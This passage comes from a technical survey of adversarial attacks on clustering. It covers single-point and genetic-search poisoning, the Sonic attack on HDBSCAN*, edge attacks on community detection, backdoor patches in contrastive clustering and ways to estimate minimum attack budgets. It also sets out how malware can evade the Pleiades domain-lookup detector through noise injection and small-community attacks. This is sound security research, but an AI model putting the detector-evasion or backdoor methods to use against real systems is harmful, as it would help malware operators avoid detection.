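1/(1 + (x − x̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄)).

The depth is 1 at the cluster's mean and falls towards 0 as the point's distance from the mean grows relative to the cluster's spread in that direction. When there are several clusters, the point's total depth is the sum of its depths in all of them. A point halfway between two distant clusters then counts as an outlier, even if it lies close to the mean of the whole dataset.

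With hundreds of features, Σ often has no inverse. In that case, they compute the depth for each feature separately and keep the smallest value. They limit the change so that the altered point is deeper than at least the shallowest tenth of the dataset.

This test is lenient for images. It checks pixels one at a time, so it can't detect an image whose pixel values are all ordinary but don't form a digit. It also rates many genuine images as outliers. If one image in a cluster of 200 has ink in a pixel that is blank in the others, its depth in that cluster for that pixel is about 0.005. This may explain how an altered MNIST image could rank deeper than 49% of the dataset even though Cinà and colleagues later found that some of its pixel values were too high for any ordinary image file.

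### What one altered point achieved

The table gives results for all six pairs of clusters. The ARI values, calculated from the published counts, compare the clustering of all points before and after the attack.

| Data | Algorithm | Points | Switched | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 and 4 | Ward | 363 | 24 | 0.75 |
| Digits, 8 and 9 | Ward | 354 | 21 | 0.78 |
| MNIST, 1 and 4 | Ward | 400 | 11 | 0.89 |
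| MNIST, 2 and 3 | Ward | 400 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Wheat seeds | k-means | 140 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Hand postures | k-means | 400 | 5 | 0.95 |

For the seeds and hand postures, the count includes the altered point, so only one untouched point switched in the seeds data and four in the hand postures data. The image counts probably include it too, since the published pictures of switched images include the altered one.

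No attack brought the ARI anywhere near 0.5, but altering one image is enough to bring it below 0.8 for both pairs in Digits. This holds even if the attacker has to use valid pixel values. After clipping, 21 images in each pair still switched clusters, and the ARI was about 0.78. The minimum budget for a threshold of 0.8 is therefore exactly one altered point, since Ward's method returns the same clustering if nothing changes.

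All the large effects occurred with Ward's method. Chhabra and colleagues leave the theory for Ward to future work, but a small example suggests a reason. Suppose there are ten points at 0, four at 5 and ten at 10.1, to be split into two clusters. Ward's method first groups the identical points, then chooses the merge that least increases the within-cluster sum of squares. Merging clusters of a and b points whose means are a distance D apart increases it by ab/(a + b) · D². Merging the middle four with the left group adds 71.4 and merging them with the right group adds 74.3, so they join the left. If the attacker moves one of the four from 5 to 5.3, the increases become 73.6 and 72.1, and all four join the right group, including the three that the attacker did not move.

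If a k-means clustering had put those four points on the left, it would not change, because they would still be well inside its boundary. With Ward's method, the damage depends on the size of the branch that switches, and a branch could contain 24 images as easily as four. In line with this, when Cinà and colleagues attacked the pair 1 and 4 in Digits with their own method, they moved exactly 24 images in every run, however large a change they allowed.

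Damage can also increase in jumps with other algorithms. In *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, Zheng and Li (2025) shifted five points in a dataset of iris measurements and grouped the data with convex clustering. No labels changed until the shift reached a certain size, and then six changed at once, so at least one must have belonged to a point that was not shifted. An experimenter who tests only a few sizes of change could easily miss where such a jump occurs and overestimate the minimum budget.

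### Altering many points together

A year before their one-point attack, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) described an attack that altered small groups of points, in *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models*. They selected about 1% of the data, taking the points of one cluster nearest to the centre of the other. They added the same change to each point and used a genetic algorithm to choose its size, working through the features a few at a time.

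In their demonstration on 5,000 artificial points, they added 0.488 to both coordinates of 50 points and reported a Frobenius distance of 730.87. With two clusters, the squared distance is 2m(n − m) when m of n points switch clusters, so the reported value corresponds to m = 54. At least four of the points that switched must have been untouched. This looks like spill-over, although rerunning k-means can sometimes move a few borderline points too. The team made spill-over the aim of its next attack.

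Applying the same change to all the points simplifies the search but rules out most possible attacks. Cinà and colleagues instead let each altered value change independently. Their attacker alters the points in the victim cluster that are nearest to the target cluster's centre.

A candidate attack is a table of changes to those points. The search starts with one random candidate and repeats the following steps:

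1. *Choice.* Pick one earlier candidate at random, favouring those with better scores.
2. *Crossover.* With probability 0.85, mix the picked candidate into the latest one. Each entry has a probability of 0.85 of coming from the picked candidate.
3. *Mutation.* Give each entry a 5% chance of receiving random noise between −δ and δ, then clip it so that no change exceeds the limit δ.
4. *Zeroing.* Give each entry a 0.1% chance of returning to zero, which undoes that part of the attack.
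5. *Query.* Run the clustering on the altered data, score the result and add the candidate to the collection.

After 110 queries, the attacker uses the best candidate found. A conventional genetic algorithm would test a whole population in every generation and use up the queries much faster.

To speed up the search further, Cinà and colleagues allow each feature to change only in the direction from the centre of the victim cluster to the centre of the target cluster. The search then only has to find the size of each change. They say this made the attack less sensitive to its settings.

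The choice step favours good candidates only slightly. The probability of picking a candidate is proportional to e^(−l), where l is its AMI plus a small penalty for the size of the attack. Since AMI runs from about 0 to 1, a candidate that destroys the clustering is only about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that does nothing. If one candidate in 100 destroyed the clustering and the rest did nothing, the search would pick the successful one about 2.7% of the time. It therefore relies heavily on random exploration and on keeping the best result found.

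Zeroing also does little in large attacks. With 200 images of 784 pixels each, mutation changes about 7,840 entries per round, and zeroing resets about 157. When Cinà and colleagues varied the two rates on MNIST, attacks with more zeroing altered fewer pixels, while attacks with more mutation were stronger but altered more pixels. The number of switched images stayed constant over a wide range of settings, as one would expect if whole branches of Ward's tree switch together.

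### The curves for three algorithms

Cinà and colleagues repeated each attack five times and averaged the results. *k-means++* is k-means with a rule for spreading out the initial centres.

| | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 1,600 images | 1,600 images | 1,400 posts |
| Algorithms | k-means++, Ward, spectral | k-means++, Ward, spectral | ensembles of k-means and of spectral |
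| Share of victim cluster altered | 0.01–0.6 | 0.01–0.6 | 0.01–0.3 |
| Largest change, δ | 0.05–1 | 0.01–1.5 | 0.001–0.3 |

On FashionMNIST, AMI fell similarly for all three algorithms as the attacker's limits grew. k-means++ was more robust than spectral clustering, and the gap was wider on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector coordinates used in spectral clustering may be less robust than the original features.

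The search itself may account for part of that gap. In a separate test on FashionMNIST, with a quarter of the victim cluster altered and δ = 0.2, the attack took longer to converge against k-means++ than against spectral clustering. A cap of 110 queries may therefore have stopped the attack on k-means++ before it did all the damage it could, making the algorithm look more robust than it is.

On the newsgroup posts, Cinà and colleagues attacked two ensembles, each of which produces several clusterings and keeps the one with the most compact and well-separated clusters. One ran k-means 20 times from random starts, and the other ran spectral clustering with three similarity measures. The attack significantly damaged both, though the ensemble seemed to help spectral clustering while the changes were small. Choosing a clustering this way is a weak defence because an attacker who moves points well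 inside the wrong cluster can make the wrong grouping look compact and well separated.

The low-budget end of the FashionMNIST curves gives better evidence about robustness than the high-budget end. At the largest setting, the attacker alters 480 of the 800 ankle boots, and those images alone could lower the AMI to 0.24 if they were clustered with the shirts. The range of δ also suggests that pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so at δ = 1 the attacker could turn a boot into a picture of a shirt, and an algorithm that then grouped it with the shirts would be working correctly.

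Optimising ARI, AMI or the Frobenius distance gave similar results on FashionMNIST, probably because there were two equal clusters and the attack moved points from one to the other. In that setting, each extra point that switches clusters makes all three measures worse, so they rank the candidate attacks in the same order. The result may not carry over to datasets with many clusters, where the measures can rank attacks differently.

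### What the convergence theorem promises

Cinà and colleagues prove that their search reaches a global optimum with probability 1 if it runs forever. The proof requires that the search can get from any permitted candidate to any other and never discards the best one found. Random guessing from the same finite set of candidates would have the same guarantee.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the probabilities behind it can be extremely small. Suppose a good attack requires changing ten particular pixels at once. Mutation selects all ten in the same round with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The search may find the attack sooner if changing only some of those pixels improves the score, because it can then build on those changes. But if the clustering algorithm's output changes in steps, the first nine changes might have no effect.

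The theorem also assumes that each candidate has a fixed score, but k-means++ can return different clusterings of the same data. Even if the search found the optimum, that would be the best combination of damage and size penalty, which may not be the smallest attack that reaches a given threshold.

### Sonic

The genetic attack reclusters the entire dataset for every query, although most points haven't changed. This is slow for density-based algorithms such as HDBSCAN*, whose running time can grow with the square of the number of points. Villani and colleagues designed *Sonic* in 2024 to avoid this repeated work and published it in *Information Sciences* in January 2026.

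Sonic tests candidates on FISHDBC, an algorithm that approximates HDBSCAN* and can take in new points without starting again. FISHDBC keeps a network of links between nearby points, which it follows to find the neighbours of each new point. The setting *ef* controls how thoroughly it searches. Higher values give a closer approximation to HDBSCAN* but take longer.

The attack has four stages:

1. Process the points the attacker can't alter, and save the result.
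2. Add the attacker's points, still unaltered, to a copy of the saved result. This gives the reference clustering.
3. For each candidate, add the altered points to a fresh copy and compute the AMI between the resulting clustering and the reference.
4. Create new candidates by choice, crossover, mutation and zeroing, and repeat for 110 rounds.

The attacker then uses the best candidate against HDBSCAN* itself. Unlike the earlier attack, Sonic starts with no changes, and its mutation step pulls points towards nearby ones so that clusters tend to merge. Villani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target algorithm and can therefore choose a suitable stand-in.

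Compared with running HDBSCAN* for every query, Sonic was 84 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 27 times faster on MNIST when 1% of the points were under attack. With 10% under attack, it was 22 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 8 to 10 times faster on MNIST. A smaller gain at 10% is expected because Sonic has to reprocess every altered point for each candidate. If both algorithms took the same time per point, Sonic could be at most about 100 times faster at 1% and 10 times faster at 10%. The 22-fold gain on CIFAR-10 exceeds this limit, so FISHDBC must also have needed less time per point than HDBSCAN*.

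Sonic, the faster search, did about as much damage as the slower attack. On MNIST, with s = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, Villani and colleagues lowered the AMI of HDBSCAN* to 0.15 with Sonic and 0.18 with the slower attack. On the newsgroup posts, with s = 0.05 and the same δ, the scores were 0.68 and 0.69, respectively.

The MNIST attack altered at most 40 of 4,000 images. If only those 40 had switched clusters, the AMI would have stayed at about 0.93, so most of the damage must have come from unaltered images switching clusters. This would happen if the altered images formed a bridge that merged the two clusters. Altering a small share of points can therefore do disproportionate damage to a density-based clustering.

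These results come from unusually clean data. Villani and colleagues chose pairs of classes that the algorithms separated well, and kept the images closest to the average of each class. Before the attack, HDBSCAN* had an AMI of 0.96 against the true labels on MNIST and 1.00 on FashionMNIST. Ordinary data would have more points in the gaps between clusters, so an attacker might need fewer altered points to join them.

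Villani and colleagues report that all their searches converged within about 110 rounds, but they stopped every run at 110. A score that has levelled off by then could still improve later, particularly if the next improvement requires several changes at once.

### Altering more points or changing them more

On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Villani and colleagues did more damage by altering many images slightly than by altering a few heavily. The way HDBSCAN* handles sparse regions may explain this. If the attacker moves a few images far into the gap between two clusters, the algorithm may treat them as noise because they have too few neighbours. Many images that each move a shorter distance can fill part of the gap densely enough to connect the clusters. If this explanation is right, then beyond a certain size of change, altering more images would do more damage than moving them farther.

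On the newsgroup posts, the two limits traded off smoothly, so the minimum number of altered points at δ = 0.4 would be hard to predict from the minimum at δ = 0.2. For data like this, it is better to report the fewest altered points that reach the threshold at each of several values of δ. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, one or two values of δ may be enough, provided they are large enough for some number of altered points to reach the threshold.

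## Running attacks on graphs and on learned representations

Some data form a network, such as people who message one another or computers that look up web addresses. A graph represents the network as nodes joined by edges, and *community detection* groups nodes that have many edges among themselves and few to the rest. Attackers mostly change edges, so their budget is usually the number of edges changed. Other systems train a neural network to learn features from raw images, then use those features to group the images. An attacker can act before or after the neural network learns its features, and the budgets for the two attacks measure different things.

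### Edges, nodes and reach

Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise, and let A′ be the same table after the attack. The edge budget is

b = Σ |Aᵢⱼ − A′ᵢⱼ| over all pairs with i < j.

Moving an edge costs 2, one for the removal and one for the addition.

Papers also report edge budgets as percentages, and the choice of base greatly changes the figure. Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026), in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, try to hide one community and measure the budget as a share of the edges inside it. Their artificial networks have 1,000 nodes with 25 edges each on average, or 12,500 edges in total. If a community has 40 nodes and 90% of their edges stay inside it, it has 450 internal edges. A budget of 15% is then 67 changes, or about 0.5% of the network's edges.

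The damage to a clustering depends on which edges change as well as how many. *G-NAC* (2026) tested random damage to graphs that connect each data point to its nearest neighbours. Across 73 clustering tasks, deleting half the edges left its method's mean ARI unchanged at 0.80. Rewiring 5% of the edges lowered it to 0.67, and rewiring half lowered it to 0.42. Random deletion thins every community about equally, while a rewired edge often links a point to the wrong community.

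A deliberate attacker can delete the edges whose loss does the most damage. Manatova and colleagues found that deleting edges inside a community generally hid it better than using the same budget to add edges to outsiders. Communities were hardest to hide when they had few outside edges and their members had distinctive features. Their own method also alters the features of some nodes, so its budget needs two numbers, one for edge changes and one for feature changes.

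An edge count is also a poor measure of how noticeable an attack is. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization*, point out that removing one edge can cut a node off from the network. Their attack therefore removes two edges and adds two at a time, so that every node keeps the same number of edges. The smallest possible attack then requires four changes, equal to 5% of the 78 friendships in one of their test networks, a karate club.

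Fang and colleagues search for the best trade-offs between edges changed and ARI lost, so one search produces an approximate security evaluation curve. They also show why a fall in modularity, a common score in this field, is a poor measure of damage. Modularity compares the number of edges inside communities with the number expected by chance. In an artificial network of 200 nodes, splitting the largest community in two raised modularity from 0.41 to 0.73, although the ARI fell to 0.69.

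A budget should also specify which edges the attacker can reach. In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to hide chosen researchers in a network of 5,304 researchers and 28,464 co-author links, allowing one edge change per chosen researcher. Their attack trains a surrogate neural network to detect communities, ranks the possible changes by how far each would push the chosen researchers apart, and makes the highest-ranked ones.

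One of their scores, M2, is the share of all other researchers who are in a community with at least one of the chosen authors. A higher value means the chosen authors are better hidden. M2 was 34% before the attack. With the same number of changed edges each time, it rose to 45% when the authors could change edges only among their immediate neighbours, 59% when they could reach two steps away, and 63% at three steps.

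These results are for the surrogate itself, so an attack on an unknown algorithm might need a larger budget. The goal is also narrow, so the ARI for the whole network would barely change if the attack moved only the chosen authors.

### Hiding malware from a graph-based detector

Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, measured how much an attack harms the attacker's own operation. They targeted their reimplementation of Pleiades, a commercially deployed system that detects malware from failed domain-name lookups. Some malware generates hundreds of domain names a day and tries them until it finds one that its operator has registered. Machines with the same infection therefore have failed lookups for the same names.

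Pleiades builds a graph linking machines to the failed domain names they looked up, clusters the names by those links, and passes each cluster to a classifier that identifies the malware family. Chen and colleagues used 12 days of traffic from a telecommunications company, with about 262,000 machines and 1.8 million failed names a day.

They compared three levels of attacker knowledge. The minimal-knowledge attacker sees only the infected machines and public information. The moderate-knowledge attacker also has a surrogate dataset, the traffic of a university with 8,782 machines. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the defender's whole graph. "Minimal" refers only to the data, since even that attacker knows the algorithms and their settings and can test clusters on an equivalent classifier.

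The first attack, *targeted noise injection*, makes infected machines look up an extra, harmless-looking name for every real one. Each extra name gets the same edges as the name it copies, so the algorithm puts both in the same cluster. In one malware family with 618 names and 10 infected machines, the graph contained 48% of the possible edges, or about 3,000. Copying every name once would add about 3,000 more.

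With spectral clustering, the classifier mislabelled 0.4% of 267 malware clusters before the attack and all of them afterwards. More knowledge didn't help the attacker, as the classifier's median confidence in the correct family fell to 0% under the attacker with minimal knowledge and 10% under the one with perfect knowledge. This is probably because the minimal-knowledge attacker invented names, while the perfect-knowledge attacker borrowed unpopular names from the defender's data.

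This attack can defeat the detector without changing how the original names are grouped. If the malware's names stay together and only the injected names join them, the ARI on the clean points is still 1, so no budget would count as breaking the clustering even though the detector has stopped working. Chen and colleagues restored most of the detection without changing the clustering. They retrained the classifier on noisy clusters, and it then mislabelled an average of 7.3%.

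Noise injection makes the attacker more conspicuous, but about 91% of infected machines already looked up more names that failed to resolve than 95% of all machines did, so the extra lookups barely changed their rank. The rest rose on average from the 70th percentile to the 89th with one extra name per real name, and to the 94th with two.

In the *small community attack*, the operator gives up some names, or has fewer machines look up each one, until the group is too small for the algorithm to detect. Spectral clustering keeps only a limited number of eigenvectors, and small groups have little influence on them, so their names end up in one huge, mixed cluster. Chen and colleagues measured the operator's loss as a fall in *density*, the number of remaining edges divided by the number possible between the original machines and names.

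The family with 618 names had a density of 0.48 before the attack. The table gives the highest density at which the names still disappeared reliably.

| Defender's method | Highest density | Density lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral, 35 eigenvectors | 0.61 | 0 |
| Spectral, 80 eigenvectors | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Spectral, 200 eigenvectors | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Spectral, 300 eigenvectors | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| node2vec | 0.065 | 0.415 |

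*node2vec* learns each node's features from random walks through the graph. Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping more eigenvectors increases the budget an attack needs, but by their own figures that budget falls between 200 and 300 eigenvectors.

With 35 eigenvectors, the operator could keep 380 names and have all ten machines look up every one. This wouldn't reduce the graph's density. If the original edges were evenly spread, dropping the other 238 names would remove about 1,100 edges, and having every machine look up the remaining names would add about 2,000. The attack would therefore be large when measured by an edge budget, even though the operator would lose 238 names and no connectivity.

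Chen and colleagues also report that a minimal attacker who chose at random how much to give up would succeed 75% of the time with 35 eigenvectors, but many of the successful choices give up nearly everything. Among those that sent the names into the huge cluster, the median density was only 0.078.

The same group of machines was easier to hide in a larger network. When Chen and colleagues kept only 10% of the telecommunications company's machines along with the infected ones, most versions of the attack failed. An attacker who practices on a surrogate network smaller than the target will therefore tend to sacrifice more than necessary, and may sacrifice too little if the surrogate is larger.

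### Three attacks on deep clustering

Deep clustering trains a neural network to turn each image into features that group well. In *contrastive* clustering, the software makes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of every image, and the network learns to give both the same features and the same cluster. After training, the operator usually freezes the network and uses it to sort new images.

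| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the budget measures | Where the damage appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Data the model learns from | Points altered or added, and size of change | Clean points |
| Input perturbation | Images given to the frozen model | Images altered, and size of change | The altered images |
| Backdoor | Training data, then later images | Share of training data poisoned, plus the trigger | Images with the trigger |

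The attack by Cinà and colleagues on neural network features counts as ordinary poisoning, because they reclustered all the data afterwards and one altered point could affect many others.

With a frozen model, an altered image affects only its own cluster assignment. If the attacker alters a share s of the images, matched accuracy can fall by at most s. Accuracy can't fall from 0.92 to 0.5 unless the attacker alters at least 42% of the images, however much each one is changed. Poisoning has no such limit, as Villani and colleagues showed by altering at most 1% of their MNIST images.

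### Perturbing inputs after training

In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) attacked six frozen models. The attacker knows the dataset but not the model, and can see the probabilities the model assigns to each cluster. They trained a *generator*, a neural network that takes an image and produces a change to add to it. The training rewards changes that push the cluster probabilities far from their original values, and penalises changes whose Euclidean length exceeds a limit ε. Because only a penalty enforces the limit, the changes to individual images may exceed it.

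The attack altered every image in the test set. These are the scores against the true labels, before and after:

| Model | CIFAR-10, ARI | CIFAR-10, accuracy | STL-10, ARI | STL-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.64 → 0.00 | 0.79 → 0.10 | 0.73 → 0.00 | 0.85 → 0.12 |
| MiCE | 0.69 → 0.12 | 0.83 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.43 |
| NNM | 0.71 → 0.09 | 0.84 → 0.41 | 0.65 → 0.07 | 0.81 → 0.25 |
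| SCAN | 0.66 → 0.06 | 0.82 → 0.48 | 0.62 → 0.02 | 0.79 → 0.22 |
| SPICE | 0.84 → 0.10 | 0.92 → 0.36 | 0.87 → 0.00 | 0.94 → 0.16 |
| RUC | 0.81 → 0.08 | 0.90 → 0.33 | 0.74 → 0.07 | 0.87 → 0.30 |

Both datasets have ten classes, so the lowest possible accuracy is 0.10. Most of the altered images ended up in a few clusters. RUC is an add-on that trains a model to resist altered images. Models trained with it still failed, though defeating them generally took larger changes.

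These scores show that altering every image within the chosen limits is enough to degrade the clustering, but not how few images or how small a change would be enough. Chhabra and colleagues also varied ε on STL-10, and the scores fell towards zero as ε grew. Such a curve gives an upper bound on the smallest change needed per image, provided the attacker can alter every image. Training a generator typically took thousands of queries, each with a batch of 256 images, whereas Cinà and colleagues allowed only 110 queries.

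The team also attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs of faces, using images prepared on a surrogate model. With ten photographs each of 28 people, NMI fell from about 0.97 to 0.62. A score of 0.62 is worse than it looks, because randomly sorting the 280 photographs into 28 groups of ten would score about 0.37.

### The same drop from two different budgets

Suppose a frozen model has correctly split 1,000 images into two clusters of 500. In each cluster, 50 images lie 0.15 from the boundary and 450 lie 1.9 from it. One attacker shifts every image 0.2 towards the boundary, and the 100 nearest images cross it. Another attacker controls only 100 of the distant images, 50 from each cluster, and shifts each one 2 towards the boundary, so all 100 cross it.

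| | Small change to every image | Large change to a few |
|---|---|---|
| Images altered | 1,000 | 100 |
| ℓ2 size, one image | 0.2 | 2 |
| ℓ2 size, whole dataset | 6.3 | 20 |
| Matched accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ARI | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The attack that makes the small change alters ten times as many images as the other but changes each one a tenth as much, so which attack looks larger depends on whether the budget counts images or measures the change to each. Neither is the smallest possible attack, because an attacker who knew which images lay near the boundary could alter only those 100, by 0.2 each.

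The result also holds only while the model stays frozen. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) describes a system that uses k-means to match computing jobs to machines. New jobs normally join the nearest existing cluster, but when they fit poorly, the system reclusters old and new jobs together. An attacker who alters jobs to push them into the wrong cluster therefore also poisons the next clustering. The budget for such an attack should include the number of times the system reclusters the altered data, because the same alterations can do more damage each time.

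### Planting a trigger

The 2026 paper *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* describes an attacker who adds small coloured patches to some of the training images. The patch often survives the cropping and recolouring applied during training, so the network learns it as a feature of the image and associates it with a cluster. In the main experiments, each class had its own patch during training, and at test time the researchers put patches from other classes on the images.

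The table gives the ARI of a model called CC, on clean images and on the same images with a trigger:

| Training images poisoned | ImageNet-10, clean / trigger | ImageNet-Dogs, clean / trigger | STL-10, clean / trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.82 / 0.52 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.62 / 0.18 |
| 15% | 0.81 / 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.01 | 0.59 / 0.13 |
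| 20% | 0.86 / 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.02 | 0.62 / 0.11 |

The patch has almost no effect on a model trained on clean data, so the damage comes from what the poisoned model has learned. The smallest poisoning rate that brought the score on triggered images below a threshold of 0.5 was 15% on ImageNet-10 (1,950 images) and 5% on STL-10 (650 images). A lower rate might work on STL-10, since 5% was the lowest tested and did the most damage. ImageNet-Dogs is below the threshold before any poisoning, so its minimum budget is zero.

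These rates depend on the model and the patch. With 10% of ImageNet-10 poisoned, the triggered ARI was 0.52 for CC but 0.05 for another model, VTCC. A patch 50 pixels wide did more damage than one 40 or 60 pixels wide. The experiments also used the true classes to choose the patch for each image. The paper's threat model assumes an attacker without labels, who might need to poison more images.

The loss of accuracy doesn't measure whether a backdoor works. On clean images, the attacker wants no loss at all. On triggered images, the attacker wants each image to land in the cluster associated with its patch, and accuracy can't show whether it did. Suppose there are ten equal classes and every patch works perfectly:

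- If all images of one class get the same wrong patch, and each class gets a different one, whole classes swap clusters. The images are still grouped exactly as before, so the ARI and matched accuracy are both 1.
- If each image gets one of the nine wrong patches at random, every class scatters across nine clusters. The ARI is about 0.01 and matched accuracy is 0.11.

A patch that sent images to random clusters would also give an ARI of about 0, although the attacker would have no control over which cluster each image went to.

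On STL-10, the paper reports triggered accuracy of 9.3%, 9.6% and 8.4% at poisoning rates of 5%, 15% and 20%, all below the 10% minimum for matched accuracy with ten classes. The researchers may have kept the pairing of clusters with classes from the clean images. Accuracy would then count swapped classes as errors, but it still wouldn't show which clusters the triggered images were assigned to.

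A direct way to measure steering is to compare the share of triggered images assigned to the intended cluster with the share of the same images assigned there without the patch. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* reports only NMI, ARI and accuracy, so its poisoning rates are budgets for disrupting how triggered images are clustered. Steering them to a chosen cluster could take a larger budget.

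## Estimating the minimum budget from attack runs

A single attack run gives the score that one search reached at one budget. Estimating the minimum budget takes many runs, and the same runs can produce different estimates depending on how the experimenter summarises them.

### The procedure

1. *Fix the definitions.* Choose the unit of effort, the score, the reference clustering and the threshold before running any attack.
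2. *Measure the clean algorithm.* Rerun it without an attack, and make sure the threshold lies below the scores it gives on its own.
3. *Choose a grid of budgets.* Start at one point, or one changed entry, and go high enough for the attack to succeed.
4. *Run the attack at each budget with several seeds.* A seed determines a run's random choices.
5. *Keep the best attack so far.* At each budget, use the lowest score that the run reached at that budget or any smaller one. An attacker who may add 20 points can always add only 16.
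6. *Count the successes.* Find the smallest budget at which a stated share of runs, such as 80%, score at or below the threshold.
7. *Report an upper bound.* Give the budget with the number of runs, the number of queries and the uncertainty in the share.

The grid should be finest at the low end, because a single point can matter a lot. *Accelerating data-driven algorithm selection for combinatorial partitioning problems* (2024) gives an example in which the accuracy of k-means++ depends heavily on whether one outlier is present. On FashionMNIST, Cinà and colleagues altered between 1% and 60% of the victim cluster, trying 20 values in that range. If they spaced these evenly, the two smallest attacks altered 8 and about 33 of the cluster's 800 boot images. An attack that first succeeded with 33 altered images might also have worked with 9.

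The meaning of the share of successful runs depends on what changes between runs. If only the attacker's search changes, one success shows that the budget is enough, because the attacker can run every search and use the best result. If the clustering algorithm's random starts change, the share estimates the attacker's chance of success, since the attacker doesn't control those starts. In their 2013 poisoning experiments, Biggio and colleagues drew a new sample of data for each of five runs. The share of successes across such runs estimates the fraction of similar datasets on which the attack would succeed with that budget.

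### A worked example

The scores in this table are invented. Each run uses a different sample of data, the score is ARI on the clean points, and the threshold is 0.5. The last two columns use the best attack so far in each run.

| Points added | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean of best | Runs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 of 5 |
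| 8 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 of 5 |
| 12 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 2 of 5 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 3 of 5 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 4 of 5 |
| 24 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 5 of 5 |

The mean crosses the threshold at 12 points, but at that budget the attack has broken only two of the five clusterings. No run scores near the mean of 0.49, since all are either below 0.1 or above 0.7. Requiring the attack to succeed in 80% of runs gives a minimum budget of 20. If the five columns were five searches on the same data, the minimum budget would be 8, because run 1 had already found a working attack of that size.

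The mean can also cross the threshold too late. If four runs scored 0.45 and one scored 0.95, the mean would be 0.55, although 80% of the clusterings had broken.

Run 4 shows why step 5 matters. Its score rises from 0.48 at 16 points to 0.62 at 20, so the search did worse with a larger budget. Counting only the scores at 20 points would give three broken runs instead of four and raise the 80% answer to 24 points.

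Five runs are too few to establish a success rate of 80%. With 4 successes out of 5, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 28% to over 99%. With 16 out of 20, it is 56% to 94%. Choosing the smallest budget that passes also favours budgets whose runs succeeded by chance, so the test is worth repeating at the chosen budget with fresh runs. Fourteen successes in fourteen fresh runs would support a rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence.

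Another common summary is the average budget at which each run first succeeds, which is 16 in this table. This average is misleading when some runs never succeed. If the grid had stopped at 16 points, the estimate would have fallen to 12, the average of the three successful runs, only because the experimenter didn't test larger budgets.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, where they looked for the fewest training labels an attacker must change to make a classifier give one test point a chosen label. On handwritten digits, an earlier method found an answer for only 8% of test points, and those answers averaged 227 labels. When they counted each failure as all 1,404 training labels, the average rose to 1,306. Reporting the median avoids inventing a number for failures, because they only need to be counted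 as larger than any budget tested.

### Why bisection can fail

Bisection can reduce the number of runs. The experimenter tests the middle of the budget range, then repeats the process on the lower half if the attack succeeds or the upper half if it fails. Searching budgets from 1 to 100 this way takes about seven tests.

This works only if success at one budget guarantees success at every larger one. That is true of the best possible attack, but not of the attacks a particular search finds.

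In Biggio and colleagues' 2013 obfuscation experiment, raising the distance limit eventually made the attack less effective. The attack hid the handwritten 3s among the 6s at limits of about 3 to 4, but above 4 the bridging images moved too far and some of the 3s separated again.

Suppose the experimenter bisects the range of distances from 0 to 12. The attack probably succeeds at 12, because each digit 3 has become an exact copy of the most similar digit 6. If the attack fails at a distance of 6, the experimenter never tests a shorter one and would report a minimum of more than 6, although a distance of about 3 was enough.

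The problem also occurs in attacks on classifiers. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, tested an older method, the KKT attack, which needs the number of added points in advance and has to start again for each number. The aim was to make an income classifier mislabel a chosen group of people. These were the results for one group:

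| Points added | About 430 | About 870 | About 1,300 | About 1,730 | About 2,160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the group | 95% | 16% | 34% | 22% | 20% |

With a threshold of 18%, only the attack with about 870 points succeeds. An experimenter who checked the largest budget first would see it fail and might conclude that no budget in the range was enough.

Random variation makes the estimate even less reliable. If each of seven tests has a 10% chance of a wrong result, the chance that at least one is wrong is 52%. A false failure pushes the estimate up, while a lucky success can make it too low.

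It is safer to run a coarse grid of budgets first, then bisect only below the lowest budget that succeeded. The result is still a valid upper bound on the minimum budget if the experimenter confirms the final attack, but the search may have missed a smaller budget that also succeeds.

### Why adding one point at a time can fail

Because a greedy search doesn't plan ahead, it can miss attacks in which several points do nothing separately but a lot together.

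Suppose an analyst cuts a single-linkage dendrogram at a distance of 2. The data have two clusters of 45 points each, separated by a gap of 6, and two clusters of 5 points each, separated by a gap of 4, with everything else far apart. The attacker can add two points. Spacing them evenly across the wider gap joins the two large clusters and lowers the ARI to 0.27.
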